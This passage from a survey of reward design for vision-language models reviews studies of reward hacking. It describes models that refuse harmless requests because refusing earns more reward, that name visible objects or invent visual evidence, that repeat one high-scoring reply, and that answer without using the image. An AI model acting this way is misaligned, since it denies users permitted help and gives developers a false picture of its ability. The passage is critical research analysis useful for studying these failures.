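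| VLFeedback | 49.0 | 50.2 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| POVID | 46.7 | 47.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 | 44.5 | 73.1 | 79.6 |

With the ordinary RLHF-V scorer, the selected answers did worse on MM-Vet than answers generated without selection. A text shortcut in the scorer can therefore make answers worse even when the policy's weights stay fixed.

#### Pairs that differ in one fact

Developers can also remove many shortcuts when they build the pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a small scoring layer on a frozen VLM that learned differences in style and length when its training pairs compared human captions with model-written ones. It reached only 36% accuracy on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, and it tended to select captions with more hallucinations. The main method instead changes one fact in a caption, such as "a red fence" to "a blue fence", so that author and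 style stay the same.

Even with these pairs, the scores were still biased by length. On one category of the benchmark, the same recipe gave 99.8% accuracy with a 2-billion-parameter VLM and 19% with an 8-billion-parameter one, because one model's scores favoured longer text and the other's favoured shorter text.

The best training pairs for reducing hallucinations came from the policy's own mistakes. A program checked candidate outputs, and the scorer learned to separate correct from incorrect ones. Choosing the best of 16 captions with this scorer reduced the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points compared with the policy's default captions. The program's object check both labeled the captions for training and measured this improvement, so the result covers only absent objects, not accuracy in general. On VL-RewardBench, a test of judges, the scorer was 61.5% accurate, below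 two scorers trained on edited captions (66.9% and 68.2%).

### Captions that are too long or too short

*CapRL* (2025) reports that some learned scorers and VLM judges favor wordy captions and others favor brief ones, which makes training unstable. *CapRL* instead gives the caption to a language model that can't see the image, and rewards the caption if that model can answer questions about the image. This checks for useful content, but a longer caption has more chances to contain the answers, so *CapRL++* (2026) adds a length penalty.

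Rewarding a model for avoiding errors can make its captions less complete. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that single overall scores reduced hallucinations quickly, but partly because the policy wrote short, cautious captions that left out more facts. Comparing captions claim by claim gave better control over the trade-off between hallucinations and omissions. *CCCaption* (2026) uses separate rewards for completeness and correctness.

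### Reward hacking with hand-written rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied automated rewards built from rules, keywords and a VLM judge, so their findings don't directly concern scorers trained on human preferences.

In their main task, Safety VQA, the model receives an image and a question, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. In a second task, Chart VQA, it answers questions about charts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on example answers, then trained them with GRPO. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results.

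#### The rewards

The first reward, R1, depends mainly on whether the model refuses. For a risky question, refusing earns 3 and answering earns −3. For a harmless one, refusing earns −1.5 and answering earns 1.5. If the model estimates that a question is risky with probability $p$, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$6p > 3(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

In the basic training set, 36% of the questions are risky, so refusing all of them earns slightly more than answering all of them.

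R1 doesn't check the content of an answer either. It subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 for replies of more than five words, so any six-word reply to a harmless question gets 1.54, while a careful 60-word reply gets 1.0.

R2 halves a slightly altered refusal score $b$ and adds credit for using words from a reference answer:

$$R_2 = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{\text{share of the reference's words in the reply}} + \text{length and repetition terms}.$$

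A reply that contains a quarter of the words gets half the available word credit. R3 adds credit for words from a list of things in the image and a penalty for words found in neither that list nor the reference. A variant for Chart VQA replaces the list with a VLM that judges whether the image supports the reply.

#### Three kinds of shortcut

Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of shortcut. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless requests because refusing earns a higher reward on average. In evidence hacking, it mentions visible objects to earn reward but doesn't use them to answer, or it invents visual evidence. In reward-form hacking, it gives nearly the same high-scoring reply to every input. One reply can show more than one of these.

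#### Measuring failures caused by training

The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of the trained model's replies that the judge labels as hacking. It includes failures that the model may already have had before reinforcement learning. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) therefore counts only questions where the trained reply $y_{\text{RL}}$ gets a higher reward than the fine-tuned model's earlier reply $y_{\text{SFT}}$:

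$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big).$$

If 40 of 100 replies show hacking, the RHR is 40%. If the reward rose on 60 of the questions and 30 of those replies show hacking, the NRFR is 50%, so hacking is more common where the reward rose than overall.

The NRFR was higher than the RHR for R1 and R2, in both the smallest and the largest model. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively creates failures. The measure alone doesn't prove this, because the earlier reply to the same question may also have been a case of hacking. Their direct comparison is stronger evidence. After the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on R1, the judge rated 54.9% of its replies worse than the earlier ones.

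#### Model size and reward design

The table gives the RHR in per cent on questions with a clear risk label.

| Parameters | R1 | R2 | R3, word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models and the reference answer both reduced hacking, but neither eliminated it. With R2, the largest model's average rating rose by 0.22 on a ten-point scale, yet 26.4% of its replies got worse. Including questions of unclear risk raised the smallest model's RHR to 48.1% with R1 and 30.6% with R2. The increase with R1 is unsurprising because R1 rewards refusing such questions more than answering them.

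Adding the image word list made hacking slightly more common at every size. Each difference is small for a test of 320 questions, but the consistent direction supports the explanation that naming objects is an easy way to earn credit. On Chart VQA, adding the VLM judge lowered the RHR from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference between these results to the verifier's reliability. But the tasks also differed, and the VLM in the reward was the same model they used as an evaluator.

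A simpler Chart VQA reward, for correct formatting alone, rose to 4.7 times its starting value while accuracy rose only 1.1 times.

#### Training algorithms

To compare algorithms, Yao and colleagues used a deliberately bad reward that gives 5 for one exact refusal sentence, 1 for similar wording and −1 for anything else. With GRPO, the RHR was between 48% and 53% for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. With RLOO, which compares each reply with the average of the others in its group, it was 67% to 68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

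GRPO's normalisation may explain its lower rate. If one of eight replies earns 5 and the others −1, that reply's advantage is 2.65 with GRPO and 6 with RLOO, so GRPO reinforces the refusal sentence less strongly at first. In the smallest model, GRPO also raised the reward most slowly, so it may appear resistant only because it had optimised the bad reward less. The advice that GRPO is the safest choice would need support from a comparison at equal reward.

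### Correct answers without using the image

Many developers check the model's final answer against a known correct answer instead of using a learned scorer. This makes it harder for the model to earn reward with a false answer, but it doesn't check how the model reached a correct one.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs on geometry questions with every image replaced by a grey canvas. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model still improved about half as much as it did with normal training, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved 78% as much. In a longer run with real images, the smaller model's benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its accuracy at finding named points in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

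Ye and colleagues fixed this by changing the questions and keeping the reward the same. The new questions asked for a coordinate of a point, such as the lowest one in a plot, without naming the point. After training on these questions, the larger model's accuracy on crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on the same questions with grey canvases in place of the plots produced almost none of this gain.

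Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, shuffled the frames of videos and measured how often a model's answer stayed the same. During training on correct answers, the share of unchanged answers rose abruptly from about 0.76 to 0.91. Penalising correct answers that survived the shuffling lowered it to 0.67 or 0.48, depending on the penalty's strength. The penalty worked better before the jump than after it, but accuracy also fell, from 82% to 61% and 55%. Xu attributes most of this drop to the loss of lucky guesses. The penalty may also have discouraged legitimate answers, since some questions can be answered from a single frame, regardless of the order of the frames.

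The same gap exists for sound. Ma and Lin (2026) found in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* that the image influenced models' answers to questions about audio roughly as much as the audio did. Rules for checking positions also have loopholes. Wang and colleagues describe in their survey of reward hacking models that draw a box around the entire image to raise their hit rate.

### How this differs from image generation

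Words are discrete, so a scorer's gradient can't pass through the finished text to the model that wrote it. CLIP's gradient could show how to shift a word's vector slightly, but the shifted vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. ReFL and DRaFT therefore have no direct equivalent for text generators, and developers rely on selection, preference pairs or reinforcement learning. ESPER, which uses reinforcement learning, does send gradients through GPT-2, but they are gradients of the probability of the words GPT-2 wrote, weighted by the reward.

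Models that write about images cannot exploit their scorers through tiny pixel changes. They instead exploit them through longer answers, favoured phrases or refusals, which developers can count automatically. False claims about the image are harder to detect. Someone who asks a generator for a black cat will notice a white one at once, but someone reading a description may not have the picture or may not check it.

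An example that Sun and colleagues present as a success illustrates the problem. A sign in a photograph reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the human reference answer concludes that the photograph shows an airport in Houston. The trained model identifies the airport as George Bush Intercontinental and says the sign gives its name. Houston has more than one airport, and the quoted text includes only the city and state. GPT-4, which rated the answers on MMHal-Bench, received a list of objects and a reference answer but no image, so it could not directly check a detail missing from both.
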